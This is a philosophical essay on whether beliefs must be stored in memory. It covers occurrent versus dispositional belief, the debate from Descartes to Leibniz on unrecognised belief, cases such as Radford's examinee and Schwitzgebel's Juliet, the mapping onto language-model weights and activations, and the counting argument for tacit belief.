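# Tacit and inferred beliefs: must a system store what it believes?

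## Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are ordinary. An adult believes that she has a head and that her coffee mug is on the desk, but she can think about only a few such things at once. People also seem to believe things they have never thought about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox. Hardly anyone has considered this, but almost anyone who has heard of both would immediately agree, so it may seem that they already believed it.

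A belief is *tacit* if a person holds it but their mind contains no record with that content. Philosophers disagree about how many tacit beliefs people have, and some doubt that the category is needed. They also disagree about whether a mind has to record something in order to believe it. This older dispute has recently extended to AI systems that answer questions in fluent prose.

People believe propositions, which are roughly what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief. People can also hope, fear, doubt or suppose that the same proposition is true, and philosophers call these states, including belief, *propositional attitudes*. Belief differs from the others mainly in its effects. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge,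 while someone who only hopes so might stop at the shop first.

### Active and inactive beliefs

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers (2025) uses this case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to explain the standard distinction between *occurrent* and *dispositional* beliefs. A belief is occurrent while it is active, as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia, and dispositional when it is inactive but could become active, like the sleeper's belief about Paris.

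The word "dispositional" comes from a wider class of statements about what a thing tends to do. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, and we can say that a woman "runs a six-minute mile" even while she is in bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) applies the idea to Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely occurs to him, but we would still say he holds this opinion while he is thinking about something else.

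This way of talking is familiar, but there is also an argument for it, which Frise (2018) illustrates with a phone in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*. You believed that your phone was in your pocket when you put it there, and you believed it an hour later when you reached for it. The simplest account is that you believed it throughout the hour. The alternative is that the belief vanished and you formed it again, which seems odd to suppose without special evidence. Frise ends up thinking that such evidence may exist, but the argument explains why most people find it obvious that they have beliefs they are not using.

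Writers are less careful about what "active" means. Some equate an occurrent belief with a conscious one. Others count a belief as occurrent if it is having any effect, conscious or not. The two definitions give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose you realise you need food for a party, picture the local market and set off. Your belief that the market sells food helped to send you there, though you never consciously thought it. *Occurrent states* (Bartlett 2018) rejects the equation with consciousness and proposes that occurrent states are active states. That definition is better for this subject because it leaves open whether the believer notices anything, and whether a believer must be conscious at all.

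The labels "occurrent" and "dispositional" are not ideal. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, points out that a key's shape is causally active when the key turns in a lock and inactive when it is in a pocket, yet nobody concludes that there are "occurrent" and "dispositional" shapes. For Byrne, believing is a single state that is sometimes active and sometimes inactive. This is a fair objection to the vocabulary, but it doesn't remove the contrast between active and inactive belief.

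### The storehouse picture

According to common sense, a belief that someone isn't currently thinking about is stored in their memory. *The Extended Mind*, by Clark and Chalmers, illustrates this with Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Until then, Clark and Chalmers write, the belief was "sitting somewhere in memory, waiting to be accessed".

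Inga once learned the address, which left a record in her memory that went unused for months or years. The news of the exhibition cued her to retrieve the record, and she could then use its content to plan her route. When she turned to other matters, the belief became dispositional again, and the record stayed in her memory. On this picture, a belief is occurrent while its record is in use and dispositional while the record is only stored.

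Philosophers often say that such a record is in the "belief box", a metaphor for how the mind uses the record, not a literal compartment in the brain. A mind can also represent things it merely imagines or supposes, so a representation of the museum on 53rd Street is a belief only if the mind relies on it in reasoning and in deciding what to do.

The storehouse is a very old idea. Frise finds it in Plato and Augustine, in various early modern philosophers and in much philosophy of the twentieth century. Psychologists now almost universally reject it as an account of human memory, because they have found that the content of a memory typically changes at every stage of its life:

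- During encoding, when information enters memory, the mind discards most of the detail, extracts a gist and fits the gist to what it already holds.
- During consolidation, when the information settles into long-term memory, the mind generates further content about its general features. Material that someone recalls has to go through this stage again before it returns to storage.
- During retrieval, the circumstances of the moment help to determine what the person recalls. A leading question can put its own suggestions into the recollection. People who have studied a list of words on one theme are prone to "remember" the theme word itself, though it was not on the list.

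Frise sums up memory as more like a factory than a storehouse. This rules out the idea that memory generally returns exactly what went in, but it does not rule out storage. Frise grants that memory stores information and that a few well-memorised facts may persist unchanged. For many people, these facts presumably include the capital of France, but may well not include the address of a museum they visited years ago.

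### What "dispositional", "tacit" and "implicit" mean

The literature uses "dispositional" in two ways, so philosophers can seem to contradict one another when they do not. In one use, a dispositional belief is one that is not active now. In the other, it is one for which the mind has stored no record with that content. On the storehouse picture, the sleeper's belief about Paris is inactive but stored. The belief about Jakarta and the breadbox, if people have it before anyone asks, is neither active nor stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that using one word for both conditions invites confusion.

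From here on, "dispositional" has only the first of these meanings and describes a belief that someone has while not thinking of it, whether or not there is a separate record of it. A *stored* belief is one whose own content the system has recorded in a form it can use; many authors call this an explicit or core belief. A *tacit* belief is one without such a record. Frise and other writers on justification use "stored" more broadly, for every inactive belief.

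Tacit belief is hard to tell apart from a *disposition to believe*, a readiness to form a belief on considering the question, because a person with either would promptly say "yes" when asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. A reader who had never considered this presumably had no such belief in mind or in memory, but according to the entry, one may want to say that the reader tacitly believed it, since they would have assented on hearing it. Byrne would resist that inference, because a person who is disposed to believe something does not thereby believe it, just as a glass that is disposed to break is not thereby broken. The reader's readiness to agree might be a sign of a belief they already had, or it might be only a disposition to believe.

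Psychologists use "implicit" in yet another sense. In *Implicit Memory*, Schacter (1987) defines implicit memory as improved performance on a test because of a recent event, without conscious recollection of that event. Someone might memorise pairs of words, such as bird with truck and stove with desk, and two weeks later recall almost none of them. If they learn the forgotten pairs more easily the second time, they have retained something from the first session. This is nearly the reverse of tacit belief. A person with a tacit belief can answer a question immediately with no record of the answer, whereas the person who has forgotten the word pairs cannot answer, even though some trace of them remains, possibly even a full record.

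Implicit bias is different from both. In social psychology, an "implicit" attitude is typically one that conflicts with what a person consciously endorses, such as a racist or sexist attitude. Researchers use indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people sort words and faces into categories. If white participants are faster when dark-skinned faces are paired with negative words than when light-skinned faces are, the researchers infer an attitude that the participants might sincerely disown. "Implicit" here refers to how researchers measure the attitude and leaves open whether the mind stores it. It is also controversial whether these tests reveal beliefs or only associations absorbed from the culture. If they do reveal beliefs, those beliefs could still be stored.

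People often say that a cyclist has tacit knowledge of how to balance. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle emphasized the difference between knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and knowing that something is the case, such as that Seoul is the capital of Korea. Some philosophers have tried to reduce knowing how to knowing that. Unless they are right, and cyclists hold many beliefs about minute adjustments of weight and steering, the ability to ride does not consist of tacit beliefs, because it has no proposition as its object that could be true or false.

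### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers have three main accounts of what it is to believe something, and the accounts give records very different places.

According to *representationalism*, to believe something is, in the central cases, to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", though others have compared them to maps.

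According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and (on some versions) feel as if it were true. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, defends a version that includes conscious experience. For example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there for one and to feel surprised on finding none. On this view, it doesn't matter what internal mechanism produces these dispositions.

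According to *interpretationism*, a system believes whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, an observer can make sense of her behaviour by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Daniel Dennett, who with Donald Davidson is the most prominent interpretationist, her having the belief consists entirely in her behaviour fitting that pattern.

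Only representationalism makes an inner record part of what believing is, and even its supporters commonly make an exception for tacit beliefs.

### Language models, weights and activations

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. By adding a word and repeating the process on the longer text, it can write out an answer to a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. The program is a neural network, which means that it turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *weights* are the numbers in the network that determine how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. During training, the developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's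 predictions come closer to the words that actually followed. The weights then stay fixed while the model answers. The *activations* are the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ from one question to another.

Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. This is appealing as a rough correspondence. When nobody is running a model, it has no activations concerning France, just as a sleeping person has no active thought of France, but in both cases something persists that will produce the answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital. However, the correspondence covers only the contrast between active and inactive attitudes. The same weights produce answers to questions that appeared a thousand times in the training text and to questions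 that never appeared there, so saying that a belief is "in the weights" doesn't settle whether it has its own record or is tacit.

A list of active concepts is also not enough to determine what a model believes. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be the content of a goal, a belief or a supposition. Many people doubt that an AI system has a mind, and so doubt that it can believe anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers avoids this problem by speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which are broad enough to include a thermostat's representation of the current temperature.

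Whether a person or machine knows that it has a belief is a separate question from whether that belief has its own record in memory. Someone might have a stored belief that they are more likely than other people to win the lottery, act on it every week, and sincerely deny it when a friend asks. Someone else, on reading the claim about Jakarta and the breadbox, might correctly say that they had believed it for years, although their memory contained no record of it until that moment.

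## Believing something without knowing that one believes it

In 1637 René Descartes remarked that many people do not know what they believe. The remark appears in Part Three of his *Discourse on the Method*, where he explains how he planned to live while he re-examined all his opinions. He adopted a provisional moral code of three or four maxims, which he compared to the lodging a person needs while rebuilding his house. The first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he grew up with, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him.

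To follow this maxim, he had to find out what those people's opinions were. He decided to go by what they did rather than what they said, because few people are willing to say exactly what they believe, and many don't know what they believe. Believing a thing and knowing that one believes it are different acts of mind, and "the one act is often found without the other".

The second reason is the interesting one, because it applies to honest people too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

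1. Believing something is one act of mind, and knowing that one believes it is another.
2. The first act often occurs without the second.
3. When people sincerely report their beliefs, they report the beliefs they take themselves to have.
4. What people do depends on the beliefs they actually have.
5. So when conduct and sincere report disagree, conduct is the better guide to belief.

Descartes states only the first two premises, but the argument also needs something like the other two. The second premise does not follow from the first, since two things can be distinct and still always occur together. Descartes gives no evidence for it, but examples are easy to find. A one-year-old who lifts a blanket to get at a toy plausibly believes the toy is under it, but she presumably has no concept of belief and so has no opinion about what she believes.

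Some philosophers nevertheless hold that believing something involves knowing that one believes it. They argue that anyone who believes something can honestly assert it, and can therefore also say "I believe it" without looking for evidence. But the one-year-old can do neither. Even for adults, the argument seems to show only that they can easily find out what they believe, not that they already know it.

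The fourth premise is shakier. Descartes had some basis for it, since he held that we pursue or avoid things only so far as our understanding represents them as good or bad. But his second maxim was to act firmly on doubtful opinions once he had adopted them, like a traveller lost in a forest who keeps walking in one direction even if he picked it by chance. Someone watching the traveller might well conclude, wrongly, that he believed there was a village ahead. An observer has to know something about a person's aims and policies, as well as their conduct, to infer what they believe.

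A belief is *unrecognised* if someone has it without believing that they have it. They may deny having it, or the question may never have come up.

### Awareness of every thought

Descartes seems to contradict this elsewhere. In the objections published with his *Meditations* in 1641, the theologian Antoine Arnauld argued that there may be many things in a mind of which it is not aware. For example, an infant in the womb has the power of thought but is not aware of it. Descartes answered in the Fourth Replies that we cannot have a thought without being aware of it at that moment, and that the infant is aware of its thoughts but doesn't remember them later. If believing is an act of thought, and we are aware of every such act, it is hard to see how people could fail to know what they believe.

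According to Paul (2018), in *Descartes's Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt*, Margaret Wilson and Edwin Curley concluded that Descartes was inconsistent. Other commentators try to defend him by distinguishing kinds of awareness. They rely heavily on a 1648 letter to Arnauld, in which Descartes calls an infant's pain from gas a "direct" thought. An adult who feels something may also notice that he has never felt it before, and Descartes calls this second perception "reflection".

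Hatfield, in *Transparency of Mind*, uses this distinction to explain both passages. On his reading, we have a basic awareness of all our thoughts, but we notice only some of them, and we know that we have a thought only if we notice it. He adds an example from the Sixth Replies. We judge how large an object is from its apparent size and its distance, but habit makes the judgement so fast that we mistake it for simple seeing. Simmons (2012), in *Cartesian Consciousness Reconsidered*, similarly argues that Descartes could treat all thought as conscious because he had the resources to distinguish types and degrees of consciousness.

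Paul goes further and argues that, for Descartes, even looking inward does not guarantee knowledge. People who examine their religious beliefs, for example, may overestimate how strong those beliefs are. Paul uses "knowledge" to mean certainty that no doubt can shake, and he argues that ordinary awareness of a thought falls short of it.

This standard seems too high to explain the passage about conduct. If Descartes's neighbours had lacked only absolute certainty about their beliefs, they could still have told him correctly what they believed, and he would not have needed to watch them. They must have been wrong about their beliefs, or had no view about them. Hatfield's reading explains this better, because a person can easily be wrong about something they have not noticed.

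The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) takes the opposite side and attributes to Descartes the doctrine that all our thoughts are evident to us. It argues that he needs the doctrine for his proof of his own existence, in which having a thought, such as "I am doubting", is enough for him to know that he has it. But the doubter in that proof is attending to his doubt, whereas Descartes's neighbours might have gone years without considering what they thought about, say, the duties of a subject to a king. Descartes also says in the Fourth Replies that we are not always aware of the mind's powers, as opposed to its acts. A dispositional belief might count as a power, which would remove the conflict, but the passage about conduct explicitly calls believing an act.

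### Plato, Locke and Leibniz

Plato had a related distinction two thousand years earlier. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares the mind to an aviary. A man who has caught wild birds and keeps them in a cage possesses all of them, but he doesn't have any in his hand until he reaches in and takes one. Socrates uses the comparison to explain how people make mistakes about things they know. Someone who knows both eleven and twelve might reach for twelve when adding seven and five, and come out with eleven. (Socrates then finds fault with this explanation and abandons it.)

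Owning a bird corresponds to dispositional belief, and holding it corresponds to occurrent belief. This differs from Descartes's distinction, because the owner may know which birds are in the cage. An unrecognised belief would be more like a bird he has forgotten he owns. The aviary also cannot represent tacit belief, since each thing the owner knows is a separate bird he once caught.

Another dialogue, the *Meno*, has a harder case. Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square. The boy first proposes doubling the sides, which would quadruple the area. After more questions, he agrees that the new square should be drawn on the diagonal of the first. In a letter of 1643, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, Descartes cited this scene as a case of someone discovering truths he had not recognised in his own mind.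 It's doubtful that the boy believed the right answer all along. He first gave a wrong answer with confidence, which suggests that he only had the ability to work out the right one.

John Locke turned this doubt into a general argument against innate knowledge, which people are supposed to have from birth. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he held that no proposition can be in a mind that has never been conscious of it. Children plainly never think about the principle that a thing cannot both be and not be. If the principle were in their minds just because they could come to know it, Locke argued, then every truth that anyone ever learns would be innate. He allowed that a remembered idea can be in the mind while the person is not thinking of it, because it was conscious once.

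In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied to Locke that everyone knows countless things they are not thinking of, and sometimes can't recall them even when they need them. He asked why innate knowledge couldn't also be in the mind unnoticed, if learned knowledge can. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already trace the figure of Hercules, so that the sculptor only has to uncover it. He also distinguished *perception*, a state in which the mind represents something, from *apperception*, the reflective knowledge of that state. Leibniz accused Descartes's followers of overlooking perceptions that nobody notices, though Hatfield points out that this is not true of Descartes himself.

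The example of memory shows that people can have knowledge they acquired earlier without noticing it, but Locke had already granted this. It does not show that a truth nobody has ever considered can be in the mind as anything more than an ability to learn it. Leibniz's veined marble is meant to be an intermediate case, more than a block that could become any statue but less than a finished statue. People who think that we have tacit beliefs also need an intermediate case, because they have to say how a tacit belief differs from a mere disposition to believe.

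### The unsure examinee

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a French Canadian named Jean who insists that he knows no English history. When his friend Tom quizzes him, Jean hesitates, needs prompting and feels that he is guessing, but he gets about half the answers right, including the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. Jean is surprised when Tom tells him so, and thinks he may have picked up the date on a course about Shakespeare. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) explain in *Knowing Without Believing* that Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it. If so, the case is a counterexample to the common view that people believe whatever they know.

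Given Descartes's distinction, we can instead say that Jean believed that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not know that he believed it. The philosopher David Armstrong defended a view like this in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), using a variation on the story. Suppose that Jean's teacher had taught him the wrong date, and that he had forgotten the lesson but now "guessed" the wrong date because of it. We would naturally say that he had picked up a false belief that still affected his answers, although he was no longer conscious of it. Armstrong argued that we should describe the original case in the same way, since the only difference is that the teacher got the date right.

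This is a good argument that Jean retained something from the lesson, since people rarely get the exact years of historical events right by luck. But a surviving trace need not be a belief. Jean would not bet on 1603, or use it to work out how old Shakespeare was when the queen died. He can produce the date when pressed, but apparently can do little else with it. For a representationalist, whether this is enough for belief depends on how many of a belief's usual effects a stored record must have.

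A later version of the example makes a stronger case that the examinee has the belief. Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death and is relieved to see the question in her history test. Before she can recall the answer, the teacher announces that there is one minute left. Her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she is only guessing. Kate believed the date when she walked into the room, and she will presumably be sure of it again once she calms down. Unless her belief vanished for a minute and then came back, she had it while she thought she was guessing, so it was stored even though she didn't recognise that she had it.

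### When conduct contradicts what someone says

Jean doesn't claim to believe any other date. The harder cases for Descartes are those in which people sincerely assert one thing but act as if they believed the opposite. Schwitzgebel describes three in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good point. Kaipeng accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it on each of the next two mornings.

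Descartes's rule was to judge belief by conduct, which would mean that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent. David Hunter defends a similar answer, and calls such beliefs "alienated" because the believer herself judges them to be false. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold instead that Juliet believes what she says, because they take belief to be the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the source of Juliet's other reactions an "alief", an automatic or habitual response that may conflict with belief.

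Darrell Rowbottom and Brie Gertler also try to accommodate both sides. Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet change their minds with their circumstances, so that she believes in equality during a debate and loses confidence in it in the classroom. Gertler holds that such people have both contradictory beliefs at once.

Schwitzgebel rejects all four answers:

- Hunter leaves out everything Juliet concludes when she thinks carefully, which is also part of how she deals with the world.
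- Zimmerman and Gendler draw too sharp a line between reason and habit. A driver's habits may adjust at once when he starts parking somewhere new, while people often defend their considered opinions against good evidence.
- Rowbottom cannot say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. He also cannot explain how she could undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion.
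- Saying that Juliet believes both things is confusing unless one explains in which respects she acts on each, and once one has explained that, the claim adds nothing.

He himself thinks Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it, because she has some of the dispositions of a person who believes in it and lacks others. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Whether to call it stable depends on whether you want to play games on it or print a dissertation. Similarly, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class would do better to assume that she doesn't.

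This answer follows naturally from Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, though he thinks other accounts of belief should allow for in-between cases too. A representationalist can instead say that the mind keeps its stored beliefs in separate fragments, an option Crane and Farkas describe in their survey of the debate. This explanation suits Ben's case particularly well. He has a record of the email, since he remembers it when he sees the bridge, but he didn't retrieve it when choosing his route.

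If Schwitzgebel is right, what people do and what they say they believe are both evidence of their beliefs, and neither automatically outweighs the other. Descartes's rule still suited his purpose, because he wanted opinions to live by and needed to know which ones his neighbours lived by. Juliet could also be fully aware of her own reactions. If she does have the racist belief, she might learn of it as her students do, by observing how she behaves, and still be unable to assert it sincerely.

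### Answering the question "do you believe it?"

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans gave the best-known account of how people usually find out what they believe, which is by thinking about the subject of the belief rather than by observing themselves. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about treaties, armies and governments, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. If you conclude that there will be, you answer that you think so.

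Philosophers call this the *transparency* account of self-knowledge, because we look through the question about our minds to a question about the world. The name is unfortunate because commentators on Descartes use the same word for the doctrine that people know everything in their own minds, which Evans's account does not imply.

The method works well for finding out what you believe now. Someone who concludes that there will be a war normally thereby believes it, so "I believe there will be a war" is true. The method works much less well for finding out what you believed before the question. Suppose someone asks whether you believe that your home has more than six windows. You might remember the number, or you might picture each room and count. Either way, you end up saying "yes" and believing it, but if you had to count, you may have formed the belief by counting. Weighing the evidence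 can even replace an earlier belief with its opposite, and your sincere report will then describe only the new one.

Nishi Shah and David Velleman, in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), suggest that you can find out what you already believe by asking yourself the question and noticing your first response, without reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the state you are trying to detect. This would rule out the answer you got by counting windows. It is less helpful with Jakarta and the breadbox, where the answer comes at once but may still be newly formed. The same problem affects a language model's reports about its own beliefs.

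Evans's method also gives Juliet the wrong kind of information. When she asks herself whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent, she reviews the research and answers yes. This procedure would not reveal her classroom reactions.

Other evidence suggests that people sometimes guess at their own thoughts even when they feel they are simply reporting them. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) draws on many psychological studies in which people attributed to themselves thoughts they almost certainly never had. They made the same errors people make about other people's thoughts. The essay concludes that, at least in these cases, people were interpreting themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. This doesn't show that all self-knowledge works this way, but it supports Descartes's suspicion that a sincere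 report can be wrong.

### Recognised and stored are separate questions

If people recognise all their beliefs, contrary to what Descartes thought, then someone who believes that it is raining also believes that she believes it, believes that she believes that, and so on without end. A finite memory cannot hold a separate record for each of these beliefs, so either some beliefs are unrecognised or some are tacit. Descartes held that some are unrecognised, which leaves open whether any are tacit. His neighbours might have had a separate record of every opinion they lived by and never noticed most of them.

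The two distinctions therefore give four possible kinds of belief. The examples of tacit belief assume that people have such beliefs, and Descartes's argument does not establish that they do.

| | Stored | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | A woman learned at school that Paris is the capital of France, and knows that she believes it. | A man reads that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox and correctly says that he already believed it, though he had no record of it until then. |
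| **Unrecognised** | Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death, but panics and thinks that she is guessing. | A manager double-checks the work of each of his older colleagues. He has never formed the general thought that older people are careless, and would deny believing it. |

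## The argument that not every belief can be stored separately

The main argument for tacit belief is about numbers. Anyone who knows that the Solar System has eight planets seems also to believe that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, fewer than 900, and so on for any larger number. If the mind kept a separate record of each of these beliefs, it would need an enormous number of records about the planets alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a difficulty for a simple version of representationalism. The reasoning has three premises:

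1. People believe indefinitely many things.
2. If every belief is a stored record, each belief needs a record of its own.
3. A finite mind holds only finitely many records.

If all three are true, people believe some things that they have not stored.

Strictly, the argument works only if "indefinitely many" means infinitely many, and that is hard to defend. Reading out a typical number with a trillion digits would take thousands of years, so nobody could consider the claim that there are fewer planets than that. But the argument doesn't need numbers that long. Most people could read out a fifty-digit number in under a minute, and there are far more fifty-digit numbers than there are atoms in a human brain. Someone who knew that there were eight planets would agree at once, for any of these numbers, that there were fewer planets than that.

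### Evidence that people believe so much

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives three reasons for thinking that people have beliefs like these. His example is Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She would readily agree that there are fewer than 100 bottles, would be surprised to learn otherwise, and implicitly relies on there being fewer than 100 when she acts.

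Her agreement is weak evidence, since people can form a belief in the time it takes to answer, as they do when they count their windows. Her surprise is somewhat better evidence, because nobody has to ask her anything first. If she opened the door and found hundreds of bottles, she would be startled before she put any thought into words. She can also rely on the belief without discovering anything. If she hands a friend a small basket and asks him to bring all the beer out to the garden, she is acting as if there were far fewer than 100 bottles. But her belief that there are a few bottles would explain the basket just as well, so someone could still doubt that she also believes there are fewer than 100.

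The examples don't have to involve numbers. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett discusses AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's estimate that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. Dennett thinks this is much too low as a count of what a person believes. Besides facts he had to learn, such as that salt is sodium chloride, he counts easy ones that people overlook, such as that salt is not sugar, that it is good on eggs, that tweed coats are not made of it, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. He is sure he could list more than a thousand beliefs about salt, and do the same for many thousands of other things.

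Dennett's best-known example, from his review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. He tells his readers that this should not be news to them, though it has probably never occurred to them. They were not born believing it, so they must have come to believe it between birth and, say, the age of fifteen. But it is implausible that any of them considered the question as a child and settled it, even unconsciously, or that they learned other facts about zebras and then worked this one out.

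This argument would work even if memory were unlimited, because the mind never had an occasion to record the fact about zebras. The argument still assumes that people believed that fact before they read it. Fodor answered that people work out such beliefs only when they need them.

### Counting beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel also makes the argument using a finite number of ordinary beliefs. Cynthia has four bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in her fridge door. She believes that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there are about four bottled beers in the usual place. These beliefs describe the same bottles but differ in how they specify location, price, brand, number, container and so on. Schwitzgebel supposes that there are nine such features with ten possible values each, which makes 10⁹, or a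 billion, beliefs. If Cynthia stored only 1 per cent of them, she would have ten million records about one small part of her life.

For this count to work, the ten values must be descriptions that Cynthia would accept together, such as "in the fridge door", "in the fridge", "in the kitchen" and "at home", rather than ten rival places where the beer might be. It may be hard to find ten such descriptions for every feature, and the total falls quickly with fewer. Five per feature would give her about two million beliefs, and three would give her about 20,000. But even 20,000 is a lot of records to make while putting four bottles in a fridge, and she would have to correct many of them as soon as she drank one.

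A billion records about one fridge would be absurdly redundant but perhaps physically possible. However, everything else Cynthia knows also has many neighbouring beliefs. If each of Minsky's hundred thousand elements of knowledge had a billion neighbours, she would need 100 trillion records, roughly a common estimate of the number of connections between cells in a human brain.

### Denying that people already believe these things

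Nobody seriously disputes that brains are finite, so critics of the argument have to reject one of the other two premises. They might deny that people have so many beliefs. Perhaps Cynthia is disposed to believe that there are fewer than 100 bottles in her fridge, but doesn't believe it until someone raises the question. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi defended this distinction between beliefs and dispositions to believe, and Byrne draws it too. If most of the supposed beliefs are only dispositions, a person might have few enough beliefs to store them all.

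This is easy to accept for very large numbers, and not much harder for zebras. It makes little difference whether Cynthia already believed that her fridge held fewer than 16 million bottles. But most of the billion beliefs about beer are more ordinary. Suppose Cynthia has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and her husband tells a colleague, "Cynthia thinks there's beer in the house." On this view he is wrong, because she has not yet drawn that conclusion. Many everyday remarks about what people think would also be false, or would be loose ways of saying what they would think if asked. Whether such a remark about Cynthia was true would depend on details of her memory that neither she nor her husband could easily discover.

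Defenders of this view can still explain why Cynthia doesn't buy beer on the way home. They can say that she works out from her record that there is some in the house. But she would have to draw a new inference, and so form a new belief, every time she relied on something she had not stored in exactly that form.

### Letting one record serve for many beliefs

A critic could instead deny that each belief needs its own record. A map of the Solar System that shows eight planets represents that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 900, without extra marks for either. In *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, Kaye (1990) holds that having a belief is being disposed to use an appropriate representation, and rejects the widely held view that it is explicitly storing one. Cynthia's record of the four bottles is presumably appropriate for many purposes, so she could have many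 beliefs just by being disposed to use it in many ways.

Crane and Farkas (2026) go further in *Lack of Attitude*, proposing that when we say what someone believes, we are offering a useful model of her unconscious dispositions, not reporting robust, enduring states of her mind. If they are right, we shouldn't expect to find a separate thing in Cynthia's head for each of her beliefs, just as we don't expect a hill to have a separate part for each way of describing it.

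Accepting these views means giving up one way of explaining action. Representationalists in Fodor's tradition treat particular beliefs as causes, so that Cynthia's belief that there is beer in the fridge helps to send her to the kitchen. If one record underlies a billion of her beliefs, the record can still explain why she went, but there may be no fact about which belief sent her.

It also becomes harder to explain how someone can have one of these beliefs without the others. A guest who has never heard of Lucky Lager might see four bottles of it in the fridge door and take it for lemonade. He would believe there were four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, but not that there was any beer. His record of the bottles could be just like Cynthia's, so the difference must come from something else she has stored and he has not.

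### Dividing beliefs into stored and tacit

Representationalists have more commonly accepted the argument and concluded that only some beliefs are stored. Schwitzgebel traces this response to a debate from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, and cites Hartry Field's 1978 work and William Lycan's 1986 paper "Tacit Belief" among the earliest contributions. On this account, a person's tacit beliefs are those she could quickly derive from her stored ones. Cynthia has stored the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the fridge door is in the fridge. She can therefore quickly derive that the fridge contains four bottles of beer, that it contains fewer than five, that it contains some cheap beer, and so on. The guest cannot derive that it contains any beer, because he doesn't know what Lucky Lager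 is.

This saves storage. For the nine features with ten descriptions each, Cynthia needs one record that uses one description of each feature, plus at most nine more records per feature to link that description to the other nine. That makes at most 82 records instead of a billion. She could also reuse many of the links elsewhere, since whatever is in the fridge door is in the fridge, whether it is beer or milk.

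Dennett described much the same arrangement some years before Field. He imagined a core library of perhaps a hundred thousand elements, with an "extrapolator-deducer mechanism" that generates everything else a person believes. But he noticed that the mechanism would need information about which items in the library bear on a question and what follows from them. If it kept this information as sentences in a second library, it would need a second mechanism to consult that library, which would need a third library, and so on. Dennett took this point from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise can always ask for another. Dennett concluded that the brain must hold at least some of its information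 in a form other than sentences.

Schwitzgebel thinks the division weakens representationalism too much. If nearly all beliefs are tacit, then the cases representationalists treat as central are rare. Their rarity is only a minor weakness in itself, because central cases don't have to be the most common ones, as long as the other cases depend on them.

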